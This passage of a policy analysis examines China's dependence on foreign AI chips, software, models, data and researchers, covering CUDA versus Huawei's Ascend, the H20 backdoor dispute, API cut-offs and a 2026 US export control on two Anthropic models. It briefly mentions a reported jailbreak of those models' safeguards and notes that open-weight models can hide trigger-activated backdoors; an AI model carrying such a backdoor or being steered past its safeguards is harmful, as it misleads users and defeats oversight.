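Washington briefly tried the second of these measures in 2025, telling the main EDA companies in late May to stop selling to China and withdrawing the order in early July. The ban did not last long enough to show how long Chinese designers could have managed without those sales. Stockpiles can also delay the effect of controls. MERICS cites reports that Huawei bought large amounts of South Korean memory before controls took effect.

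Chinese engineers disagree about how far to copy the foreign supply chain. *面向“十五五”的半导体装备的挑战与机遇* (Ye Tianchun, Zhu Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on chipmaking equipment led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics, calls for China to move from "catching up and substituting" to "path innovation", for example by stacking circuits in three dimensions instead of only making them smaller. Stacking might reduce the need for the machines that China cannot buy, though new methods need special equipment too.

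In *我国人工智能芯片发展探析* (2025) ("Development of Artificial Intelligence Chips in China"), another study funded by the engineering academy, Wu Jiaqing and Ren Dapeng examined AI chips for data centres and for devices such as phones and cars, as well as experimental chips modelled on the brain. They found shortcomings in performance, technology and the supply chain, along with high costs, long development times, and a shortage of skilled people that staff turnover made worse. These last three problems have little to do with export controls. Wu and Ren recommend pursuing technical breakthroughs and supporting Chinese products in the home market, but also expanding international business, which a purely defensive strategy might neglect.

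### What Wang and colleagues count as compute security

Wang and colleagues write about "compute security" (算力安全) without defining it, but they define high-density compute as designing processors, memory, networks, power and cooling together to get as much useful computing as possible from a given amount of space, energy and money. The aim is to give large models computing support that is stable, efficient, cheap and sustainable. Of these qualities, stability is the closest to security, but their list of five challenges shows that they use "compute security" more broadly. The table pairs each challenge with the most relevant remedies.

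| Challenge | Main remedies | Does it come from foreign dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Concentrate resources on production below 7 nanometres, extreme ultraviolet lithography and Chinese design software | Yes |
| Memory and connections between chips | Advance from HBM2e to HBM3; develop chips that calculate where they store data | Partly; physical limits affect every manufacturer |
| Incomplete software | Common standards, an open-source alliance, and compilers that work with many chips | Largely |
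| Power use and heat | Liquid cooling, renewable energy and subsidised electricity | Not directly |
| Cyberattacks and hidden flaws | Minimum shares of Chinese components, Chinese processors in key sectors, and strict tests for foreign chips | Partly |

They also propose closer cooperation between universities and companies, including shared computing resources for academics who cannot afford their own.

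A country could therefore own all its technology and still have a compute security problem in this sense, because its data centres might overheat or run short of electricity, as American ones might. However, the authors put supply-chain risk first and describe the weakness of the AI chip supply chain as a strategic matter for national security.

Their examples of cyber risk have less to do with foreign dependence than their conclusion does. They mention seven flaws that Nvidia confirmed in its graphics processors in January 2025. They also cite a flaw in Ray, an open-source tool for running AI programs on many machines, that exposed thousands of servers around the world, and a malicious package that someone uploaded under the same name as a PyTorch component. These were mistakes by developers or attacks by outsiders, and they exposed users in every country. None is evidence that a foreign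 government planted a backdoor. A Chinese product could have the same flaws and would need the same checks.

Wang and colleagues also warn that open source can lead to poor software quality and undisclosed flaws, yet they recommend it for design tools, processors and AI software. The two positions are compatible if Chinese engineers inspect and maintain the code, which is presumably why the authors want subsidies for contributors. They complain that few people now take part in China's own open-source communities.

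To reduce reliance on foreign chips in finance, energy and defence, the authors would promote processors based on RISC-V, an open set of basic instructions, or on China's own LoongArch. They expect this to prevent backdoors at the root, which is too confident because a designer or factory can introduce a flaw whatever instructions a chip uses. Where China cannot yet replace chips from Intel, Qualcomm or Nvidia, they more carefully propose testing them at every stage from design to assembly. Such tests would be hard without the makers' cooperation, but they address tampering directly.

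The Chinese government requires publicly funded AI data centres to use at least 50 per cent domestic chips, according to a South China Morning Post report that Zafar cites in *NVIDIA’s GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*. The centres have had trouble complying because of software.

### Why a new chip needs new code

A model's calculations run on the chip as kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia released CUDA, its toolkit for writing kernels, in 2007. Programmers have since written a huge amount of tested CUDA code and developed tools and habits around it.

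Huawei's Ascend chips work differently. In CUDA a programmer writes instructions for one thread, a single stream of work, and the Nvidia chip runs thousands of threads in groups. *AgenticCANN* (2026) describes what the programmer must do for an Ascend chip instead:

1. Cut the data into tiles small enough for the chip's limited working memory.
2. Arrange queues so that the chip loads one tile while it works on another.
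3. Insert signals that make each stage wait until the previous one has finished.

A CUDA kernel does not contain these instructions in a form that an Ascend chip could use, so translating it takes more than a different compiler. Huawei's engineers note in *CANN Bench* (2026) that each new family of models also brings new variants of common operations, which somebody has to divide and schedule again for Ascend.

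Chinese chipmakers have taken two approaches to this problem. Moore Threads, a smaller company, offers a compatibility layer so that customers can keep their CUDA code. MERICS points out that Nvidia regularly changes CUDA and tunes it for its own chips, so the layer needs constant upkeep and will never be as efficient as good native software. Huawei built its own toolkit, CANN, which gives it more control but leaves customers with more work. A 2025 industry survey, *国产AI芯片软件生态白皮书* ("White Paper on the Software Ecosystem of Domestic AI Chips"), also contrasts the two companies. It observes that customers used to ask whether a Chinese chip existed and now ask whether it is good to use.

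The choice matters for security because users of the compatibility layer no longer need Nvidia's chips but still depend on Nvidia's decisions about CUDA. CANN removes both dependencies but may lock users in to Huawei. MERICS reported in 2025 that a model adapted to the 910B would need significant changes to run on a later Ascend chip, and that Huawei's chips still crashed often and at random.

Translation may now be getting easier, because AI can do some of the work. Progress on Ascend was slow at first. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AscendOptimizer* that there are few public Ascend kernels to learn from, unlike for CUDA. Their system sped up just over half of the 101 existing kernels it was tried on. In October 2026 Huawei reported better results in *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that write and refine kernels. Across 53 operations, the agents' kernels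 passed all 1,060 standard tests and 4,167 of 4,240 hidden ones, and ran on average a third faster than the baseline. Huawei's engineers still call such work "slow, expert-intensive", and they concede that current models write Ascend kernels less well than Nvidia ones.

DeepSeek has tried to make the choice of chip matter less. On 30 September 2026 it released an Ascend version of its tools for TileLang, a programming language that hides many of the differences between chips. In *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”*, Long quotes DeepSeek's view that an "independent and controllable" software ecosystem must begin with a general language that is easy to use and gets full speed from the hardware. DeepSeek says that most of the kernels for training its V4 models were already in TileLang, and that each now has a fast Ascend counterpart. If other developers adopt the language, they could change chip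 supplier without starting again, which would weaken Huawei's hold over them as well as Nvidia's.

### PyTorch, its Chinese rivals and the state

Most developers work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls kernels for them. Wang and colleagues list PyTorch with CUDA as software that foreign companies dominate, but the two involve different risks. Nvidia owns CUDA, whereas PyTorch is open source, and MERICS thinks Washington probably could not stop China from using it because its licence is so permissive. If relations broke down, a Chinese team could continue from the last public version, but it would lose the help of foreign contributors and have to find and fix faults by itself.

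China has alternatives to PyTorch and TensorFlow. Baidu released PaddlePaddle in 2016, and Chinese industry uses it fairly widely, partly because it comes with trained models for common industrial tasks. Huawei open-sourced MindSpore in 2020, but developers have been slow to adopt it outside Huawei's own projects. When MERICS searched Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, it found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. A search count is a crude measure, but Huawei develops MindSpore on Gitee, so any bias should favor MindSpore.

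Huawei has responded by supporting the foreign frameworks too. It writes extensions that let PyTorch run on Ascend chips, and in 2023 it joined the foundation that oversees PyTorch. Developers can keep a familiar framework and change only the layers beneath it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, argued in June 2025 that clusters of chips could make up for weaker single ones and that nobody can create a stranglehold with software (软件是卡不住脖子的), Huanqiu reported. In the same article, the commentator Liu Chunsheng counted a weak software ecosystem among the industry's five long-term shortcomings. They can both be right, because Ren was talking about whether outsiders can withhold software and Liu about whether Chinese software is good enough.

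The pattern of state support roughly follows Ren's distinction. MERICS found that the government gives chips the most support, mainly through a national investment fund set up in 2014. It leaves frameworks to large technology companies, and model developers get little direct help beyond measures such as local vouchers for renting compute. This focus on chips makes sense as a response to cut-offs, because foreign governments can stop shipments of chips and machinery much more easily than they can stop the spread of open code. It does less to address lock-in. Baidu and Huawei have good commercial reasons to develop separate software, which can cause the fragmentation that Wang and colleagues want common standards to overcome.

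State support may also create a new bottleneck inside China. Huawei leads the national effort in chips, software and frameworks, and has priority access to SMIC's most advanced production. MERICS expects other chip designers to settle for niche markets. Customers would then be less vulnerable to US restrictions but would depend heavily on Huawei and SMIC.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain the risk of flaws and backdoors in the chip and to submit proof. The agency based the request on China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

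The regulator's suspicion had a basis in American politics. Deutsche Welle's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) explains that Senator Tom Cotton had proposed in May that export-controlled AI chips include a way to check their location. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, mentions such proposals and adds that unnamed American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The statement does not identify a flaw in the H20 or report any test of the chip.

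Nvidia denied the charge at once and later published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a hidden control would help hackers and destroy trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers soon found serious faults. Nvidia also rejected comparisons with features for finding a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

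Nvidia aimed its reply at Washington as much as Beijing, because it was also trying to stop American lawmakers from requiring such controls. The reply offers only the company's word as evidence about the H20. The Clipper Chip also supports the Chinese argument, because it shows that an American government has wanted a hardware backdoor before. However, a proposal to change future chips is weak evidence about one already on sale, and the ability to build a remote switch does not show that Nvidia installed one.

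Within two weeks, Chinese authorities had also sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work, as one would expect if officials feared tampering. But the notices went to a range of companies, which would also suit officials who wanted to create demand for Chinese chips. Both motives were probably present, and either would explain the notices. If officials had been certain of a working backdoor, their most urgent problem would have been the H20s already in Chinese data centres. Nvidia had sold more than a million of them in 2024, yet the regulator's statement asked for documents and did not tell owners to disconnect any chips.

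Later writers have treated the suspicion as more certain than it was. In an article submitted less than three weeks after the summons, Wang and colleagues write that the H20 had been exposed as having a backdoor (被爆存在后门), and they use this to illustrate the danger of hardware that China cannot control.

### Moving DeepSeek from Nvidia to Ascend

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models are a good test of how hard it is to switch chips, because DeepSeek trained them on Nvidia's and others then moved them to Huawei's. The first obstacle was that DeepSeek had trained them in FP8, an eight-bit format that stores each number with an exponent and so can represent both very large and very small values. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no built-in FP8 arithmetic. Storing each model's 671 billion parameters as sixteen-bit numbers would take about 1.3 terabytes of memory instead of 0.67, so Huawei's engineers converted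 them to INT8, an eight-bit format with only 256 evenly spaced values.

Even spacing causes trouble when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. Suppose that one column of a layer's inputs reaches 100 while the others stay below 1. A single INT8 scale that reaches 100 has steps of about 0.8, so anything smaller than 0.4 becomes zero. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a remedy that includes a method called SmoothQuant. It divides each troublesome column *x* by a factor *s* and multiplies the matching weights *w* by the same factor. The result is unchanged:

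(*x* / *s*) × (*s* × *w*) = *x* × *w*

With *s* = 10, the column reaches only 10 and the steps shrink to about 0.08. The weights can absorb the change because their range is much narrower. A second method, GPTQ, then rounds the weights and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the errors.

The conversion does not appear to have made R1 much less capable. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) compares the INT8 version of R1 with DeepSeek's own online service and its published scores, and finds the results "largely comparable". The developers ran these tests themselves and left out benchmarks with inconsistent settings.

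Estimates of the time and expense involved are much rougher. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that one researcher thought moving an established project to Ascend would add at least 50 per cent to its time and expense. In *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*, an executive at a leading Chinese technology company expected about three months of disruption. These are two people's judgements about different projects, and both came before DeepSeek released its Ascend tools.

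Training is harder to move to Chinese chips than inference, which means running a finished model. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results at every step, so one failure can stop them all. If each chip failed once in 10,000 days, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every day on average, while a group of eight answering users' questions would have one about every three and a half years. DeepSeek ran into this problem when it tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, reportedly at the authorities' urging. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* mentions unstable performance and slow connections between chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference.

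The release of V4 in April 2026 went more smoothly. Huawei said that its whole range of Ascend systems could run the model within hours, the South China Morning Post reported. TrendForce (2026) notes that several Chinese chipmakers were ready on the first day, whereas chips from companies other than Nvidia had typically lagged by months. Some of the delay may have come before the release. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster attributed V4's late arrival to integrating it with Chinese chips. This is weak evidence, because the account had an interest in presenting a delay as a strategy.

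New models also run into problems on other companies' chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that V4 ran badly at first on one of Nvidia's software packages, and its staff had to fix the code. The model did not work well with AMD's software either. Only part of the work of getting a new model to run on Ascend is therefore specific to Ascend.

By August 2026 Chinese companies were running models such as V4 on Chinese chips, but most still trained their best models on Nvidia's, according to Observatorio Global. An exception was the delivery company Meituan, which trained its large LongCat-2.0 model entirely on a domestic cluster. If Nvidia's products became unavailable, Chinese users could probably keep their existing AI services running with some months of work. Developing the next generation of models would be harder, but Meituan has shown that developers could continue.

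## Foundation models, data and talent as security dependencies

Chinese scholars were calling for China to have its own foundation models in 2023, before any foreign supplier had withdrawn a model. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in China, so Chinese users had little access to lose. The scholars worried more about the influence a foreign model might have and the information it might collect than about losing access. Supply cut-offs became a larger part of their argument from 2024, when American companies, and later the American government, began to close off models that run on American servers.

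### Reactions to ChatGPT

*A Reshaped World?* (2023), by scholars at Huaqiao University in Fujian, considers what ChatGPT might mean for national security. The scholars expected a lead in large models to be self-reinforcing. A country that makes a breakthrough in algorithms or compute can apply it in other fields, and researchers elsewhere then adopt its methods. Latecomers end up depending on the leader's technical path, and the leader writes the technical rules. Poorer countries can buy core technology from the leaders and become more dependent, or go without and miss the new industry. The scholars thought countries under chip restrictions would find it especially hard to catch up.

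The scholars also argued that officials would have to give ChatGPT government documents to get useful advice, and could not rule out that it would store them or pass them on. A foreign government might also use such a system to piece together another country's port traffic and movements of key resources, and so detect preparations for war. The scholars feared that technologically weak countries would become transparent to strong ones while learning nothing in return.

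They also wrote that whoever sets a model's algorithms and content preferences would hold "discursive power" (话语性权力), meaning influence over what people read and believe. They expected the United States to use this power against China.

These concerns call for different remedies. A ministry could keep its documents private by running a model on its own servers, even if a foreign company had trained the model. Controlling what the model tells people requires a say in its training. No single Chinese model would resolve the concern about a self-reinforcing lead, which is a version of the claim that falling behind is dangerous in itself.

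The Huaqiao scholars also noticed a problem that national ownership does not solve. Large technology companies hold the data and algorithms, and the scholars warned that these companies could "hijack" state power. Their examples were Google and Microsoft, but Baidu or Alibaba would be in a similar position in China. The scholars wanted an AI development committee to coordinate the many agencies involved. They also wanted tax breaks to draw companies into basic research, because they thought Chinese companies spent far more on applications.

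In *大语言模型对国家安全的挑战与应对* ("Challenge and Response of the Large Language Model to National Security"), Mo Hongwei (2024) of Harbin Engineering University examines how large language models affect data security, cultural security and social stability. The paper appeared in a journal of the Academy of Military Sciences. Mo concludes that China must develop such models through indigenous innovation, plan this work as part of national development under the official holistic national security concept, and build an independent and controllable ecosystem for it.

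Mo's three headings all concern how a model handles data or what information people get from it, not supply disruption. A Chinese model could also leak records or mislead its users. Chinese ownership helps with these problems only if Chinese regulators can make a Chinese developer correct a fault more easily than a foreign one. They probably can, since a Chinese developer has staff and assets in China. But this argument is about jurisdiction, so it would also support strict conditions on foreign companies that agreed to operate in China.

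### How access to a foreign model can end

Customers use a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their program's requests to the provider's servers and returns the answers. The provider can see the account, payment details and internet address behind each request, and can refuse to answer it.

OpenAI used this power in June 2024, when it told developers that from 9 July it would block API requests from countries it did not support, including China. Some Chinese developers had been using the API anyway. Alibaba, Baidu and the Beijing start-up Zhipu quickly offered to move these developers to their own models on generous terms. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, said that its service for eligible Chinese customers would not change, so those customers could still use the models through another American company.

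Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further. It already barred use from China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, closed this route. As the Irish broadcaster RTÉ explained, the new rule excludes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent could therefore lose access because of its ownership alone.

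The reason Anthropic gave resembles an objection by Zhao Jingwu, the Beihang University legal scholar, that American law extends to companies abroad. Anthropic objects that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they are. Both treat a supplier's or customer's home government as a source of risk, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

Both American companies and the Chinese authorities keep foreign models out of China. The authorities block ChatGPT's website, and since August 2023 they have required providers of generative AI to the public to follow national content rules. RTÉ reported that some people in China reached ChatGPT or Claude through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. The absence of American products helped Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu develop their own, and Beijing's restrictions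 probably contributed to this as much as OpenAI's did.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government itself ended access to a model. Anthropic had released two models with a shared underlying design on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a few trusted institutions could use Mythos 5, which kept more of its capabilities. On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both under export controls by letter. According to Bao Yilong's report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *上线仅四日就遭下架* ("Taken Down Just Four Days after Launch"), the letter covered everyone outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic would need a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within the country.

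Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Amazon's cloud service withdrew them in all regions the same day. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

The stated danger was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse. Bao, citing the American news site Axios, writes that another company claimed to have broken the safeguards, and that officials wanted the models withheld while they strengthened their own defences. *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, later said the purpose was to protect infrastructure. Anthropic replied that the government had described only one narrow case, in which the model read some code and fixed its flaws, and that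 other public models could do the same. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

The order had little effect on users in China, whom Anthropic already refused to serve. It shows that a government can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, and even customers in allied countries had no protection. It is weaker evidence of a measure aimed at China, because it applied to foreigners of every nationality and in practice to Americans as well.

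Some Chinese commentators compared the order with nuclear controls. In *最先进的大模型，开始像浓缩铀一样被出口管制* ("The Most Advanced Models Are Now Export-Controlled Like Enriched Uranium"), Yuan Tai (2026) observes that nobody polices uranium ore in the ground, but governments watch it closely once it is enriched. Similarly, coding and planning skills had never triggered controls while they were spread across many engineers, but a model that made them all available to one person did. Yuan expects governments to set capability thresholds for models, as they do for the concentration of uranium-235.

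Yuan is more persuasive about customers. A company may adjust its tools to one model, train its staff on it and automate its work around it. The model then becomes part of the company's means of production, yet the company owns only a right to use a service. If the service were cut off, Yuan reckons, compensation would be no more than the last month's subscription. This is a form of lock-in in which the supplier can cut off the customer immediately. Yuan overstates the novelty of the June 2026 order, however. Washington's short-lived licensing rules of 2025 had already covered model parameters. The order was new because it shut down services that people were using.

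Science and Technology Review, a journal under the China Association for Science and Technology, interviewed several security researchers for a feature on the case, *当AI模型被按下暂停键* (2026) ("When AI Models Are Put on Pause"). The reporters wrote that the direct effect on China was greater uncertainty about foreign services for programming, drug design and cyber defence. Zhang Xiaohan of Fudan University accepted that limits on access could slow unskilled attackers. But attackers can still use open models and underground tools, while law-abiding researchers, small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software may lose their best help. Zhang also thought the American rules mixed safety judgements with geopolitical aims.

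Dai Jiarun, also at Fudan, has monitored the attack and defence capabilities of Chinese and foreign models with a team since 2024. Dai thinks that foreign AI agents are quickly getting better at cyberattacks and that China still has time to adjust its defences. The worry is that someone else can use a powerful model against systems whose defenders have nothing comparable. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes similar private unease about Mythos, a closed American model that China cannot use. Mythos could affect Chinese security even if no Chinese organisation wanted to buy it.

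The journal concluded that China should keep building its own models, software and computing systems while also improving safety evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It called for doing both at once because models are already entering production. Dai's recommendations on testing apply no matter who made the model. Evaluators would examine the whole system, including the model's tools, data and permissions, because a model that can run commands on a network is more dangerous than one that only answers questions.

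### What published weights change

Nobody abroad can turn off an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded. The trade journalist Li Daili (2026) made this point in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* five days after the June order, and added that shares linked to Chinese open-source laboratories had risen sharply. Writing in the South China Morning Post, Lo (2026) saw the order as publicity for China's open models (*US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*). Publishing weights also addresses one of the Huaqiao scholars' worries, because the documents users give the model can stay on their premises.

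Some Chinese developers have a different reason for publishing weights. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates a personal blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wants frontier AI "supplied to everyone, in an open and cheap way". Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best systems for a small minority, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent this. Liu's objection is to concentrated private power, so it would apply equally to a Chinese company that kept its best model to itself.

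The dependence that remains varies with the arrangement:

| How a Chinese user gets the model | Who could end or limit its use | What the user would still have |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign model on a provider's servers | The developer, a cloud company or their government | Past answers and the software written around the model |
| A foreign open-weight model on the user's own servers | Nobody abroad could switch off the downloaded copy, but the developer could withhold the next version | A working model that gradually goes out of date |
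| A Chinese model on foreign chips in China | The Chinese developer or regulators; foreign governments could stop deliveries of chips | A working model, and a team that could train its successor if it had enough compute |

Licences can change between model versions. In September 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the European Union from the licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 release. European companies could still run the models, but building a product with them would have been a legal risk. Meta could exclude Chinese users in the same way, though it would find the restriction hard to enforce in China.

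Weights also reveal less than source code does. They are the result of training and do not show which data the developers used, what they tried or why it worked. A user can therefore adapt a model with further training and still be unable to build the next one. An inspector also cannot tell by reading a model's billions of weights whether the developer trained it to behave differently after a particular phrase. An open-weight model can therefore contain a backdoor even if users cannot be cut off from it.

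Chinese developers may also depend on foreign models to train their own. In distillation, developers train one model on answers from another. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. If a company relies on distillation, tighter limits on foreign APIs could slow work on its next model, even though it owns the current one.

### Chinese-language and specialist data

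Developers usually begin with text from the public web, most of which is not in Chinese. In Common Crawl, a free web archive that many of them use, over 40% of pages are in English and about 5% are in Chinese. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, where outsiders cannot easily collect it. Chinese developers also train on English text, so they have more data than the Chinese share suggests, but English text helps less with Chinese law, dialects or local history.

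The Huaqiao scholars also see a security risk in international data, which contain a lot of prejudice. They think a country that dominates the management of such data could deliberately insert false material, and that models trained on it would then pass that country's views on to users. They give no example of a government doing this. Ordinary bias in old web pages is much easier to demonstrate, and it affects models from every country.

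Specialist data, such as patient records and measurements from factory machines, are scarce because the hospitals and factories that hold them have legal or commercial reasons not to share them. No foreign government can end this shortage or make it worse, so "stranglehold" is the wrong word for it. The Huaqiao scholars suggest that Chinese companies pool their data in shared databases and that lawmakers set clear limits on what data developers may use.

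The scholars also propose a regional organisation for large-model research, in which several countries would sign data-sharing agreements and appoint experts to run a joint database. This would give Chinese developers more varied data. The proposal is in some tension with the scholars' fear that data about a country's trade or citizens could expose it to foreign powers. They say the data must remain secure, but do not explain who would decide what is too sensitive to share.

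### Training, keeping and attracting researchers

To meet its need for talent, China must train enough people, persuade the best to stay and encourage others to return. Foreign governments have limited influence over most of this. The clearest exception dates from October 2022, when Washington barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. The rule cut off the supply of skilled people to some Chinese companies, which had to take experienced engineers off their projects at once.

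The Huaqiao scholars recommend larger AI departments, more courses on large models and regular internships with companies. In a sentence about people who can do research on large models, they put China's shortfall of "relevant talents" at nearly 30 million. This cannot be right, because the world has far fewer such researchers than that. A 2023 Chinese industry report estimated a shortage of 25 to 30 million digital workers of every kind, and the scholars may have used a similar figure. A shortage of people who can operate digital systems needs a different response from a shortage of researchers who can design new training methods.

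Stefanie Kam's *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"* (2026), written for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, locates the talent problem among senior researchers. China produces large numbers of AI graduates, but progress at the frontier depends on a much smaller group of experienced people, and American laboratories compete for them too.

The best-known figures on this group come from MacroPolo, an American think tank, which studied a sample of authors with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a sign of origin:

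| Share of top AI researchers in MacroPolo's samples | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from a Chinese university | 29% | 47% |
| Working at an institution in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working at an institution in the United States | 59% | 42% |

China was therefore training more of these researchers and keeping or attracting more of them, though many it trained still worked elsewhere. Among the top 2 per cent, 12 per cent worked in China and 57 per cent in the United States. These figures predate ChatGPT and, because they are based on conference papers, leave out people at companies that have stopped publishing their best work.

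Chinese AI researchers who have already settled in the United States tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, followed 100 leading researchers from this group who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. But China may not need many of them back. A 2025 study at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

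### Li and Yang on the Stargate project

In their study of Stargate, Li and Yang forecast fiercer competition for researchers. They write that the project offers high pay, good working conditions, career support and protection for intellectual property, and they recommend that China offer similar incentives. Chinese specialists abroad would get research funds under a "talent return plan" (人才回归计划), and leading foreign researchers would get good salaries, housing and schooling for their children. Li and Yang also recommend that Chinese universities revise their courses and set up training centres with companies.

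Li and Yang describe Stargate as a national programme in which the US government uses multi-year contracts, gives AI the same priority as defence, and oversees ethics, data protection and foreign investment. This goes well beyond what its backers announced in January 2025. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX planned to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. President Trump presented the plan at the White House, but the money was to come from private investors.

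The multi-year contracts and defence-level priority closely resemble a different proposal. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Li and Yang appear to have combined the two. The mistake weakens their case that China should respond to a state-led American effort with more coordination of its own. It weakens their forecast about talent less, because a well-funded private company can attract researchers as easily as a government project can.

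They also recommend contact with foreign scientists, including joint research, academic exchange and participation in international open-source projects, which they see as a way around American restrictions.

### Travel limits and company sales

Some Chinese authorities have restricted foreign contact. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly in case they revealed confidential information. Around the same time, The Information, an American technology publication, reported that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports.

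The authorities have also intervened in a company sale. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The Financial Times reported in March that two of the founders could not leave China during the review. In April the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase.

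Officials had a plausible reason to object to the sale, since Meta would have gained a working product and the team that knew how to improve it. Beijing could not have recovered the team's knowledge by keeping a copy of the code. Letting its most promising companies move abroad and sell themselves to American competitors would also have undermined its call for self-reliance.

But researchers, unlike chips, can respond to restrictions by changing their plans. Measures meant to keep people in China can therefore discourage others from coming back. A Chinese scientist in California, for example, might hesitate to accept a generous return package if it could mean giving up foreign travel. Founders who expect Beijing to block a foreign sale may also register their next company abroad from the start and hire there.

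The Huaqiao scholars saw recruitment as a matter of openness. They called on China to "break down ideological constraints" and welcome outstanding foreign teams, and proposed sending Chinese researchers abroad to teach and learn. Travel limits make both harder and reduce what China learns from others, because scientists at conferences hear about unpublished results and failed experiments as well as revealing their own.

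American policy intended to protect technology sometimes helps China keep its researchers. Since 2020, Washington has refused visas to some Chinese graduate students because their universities have links to the Chinese military. Some of these students have presumably stayed in China and joined its laboratories.

A narrower policy would do less harm to Chinese science. Employers could restrict access to unreleased models and chip designs, require the few people with access to report foreign contacts, and leave most researchers free to travel and publish. A determined person could still leave with valuable knowledge, but a general travel limit would not prevent that either, because the same person could leave for good at the first opportunity.

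## The case for selective self-reliance and open technology

Some Chinese scholars and industry experts accept that foreign governments can exploit China's dependence, but doubt that China should respond by making everything itself. They would replace the few foreign products that a rival could use against China, buy the rest from several suppliers, and share so much technology that excluding China would be difficult and expensive. They think China needs some self-reliance, but less than its keenest advocates want, and some think the search for chokepoints has become wasteful.

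### Too many chokepoints

The 2018 newspaper list named 35 chokepoint technologies for the whole economy, but researchers who search patents find far more. Yang Hangyu and colleagues at China Jiliang University scored technologies on 12 indicators in *基于专利挖掘的“卡脖子”关键技术甄别研究* ("Identifying 'Stranglehold' Key Technologies by Patent Mining") and found 305 chokepoints in analytical instruments alone. A similar study of OLED screens, *Identification and Breakthrough Strategy of Stranglehold Key Technologies from a Patent Perspective*, classed 3 of 30 technologies as Chinese strengths, 4 as mild chokepoints and 23 as severe ones.

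Patents can show that China is behind in a technology, but not that anyone intends to withhold it. In *Conceptual Discrimination of “Neck-jamming” Technology*, Li Yuxuan and Fang Weihua (2024) of Beihang University's school of public administration warn that applying the term too broadly wastes resources. They blame strangleholds mainly on a mismatch inside China between an old development model and a new stage of growth, with foreign restrictions as the trigger. In *“卡脖子”情境* ("The 'Stranglehold' Context"), Huo Ying and colleagues (2025) distinguish a stranglehold, which involves rivalry between states, political intervention and economic coercion, from an ordinary "development bottleneck" (发展瓶颈). By that test, a technology that China lacks but a dozen companies in friendly countries will readily sell is only a bottleneck.

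Who supplies a technology therefore matters as much as the size of the gap. In *地缘关系视角下的关键核心技术“卡脖子”风险识别研究* (2026), Zhao Yiming and colleagues, three of them at Wuhan University, include relations with other countries when they rate stranglehold risk.

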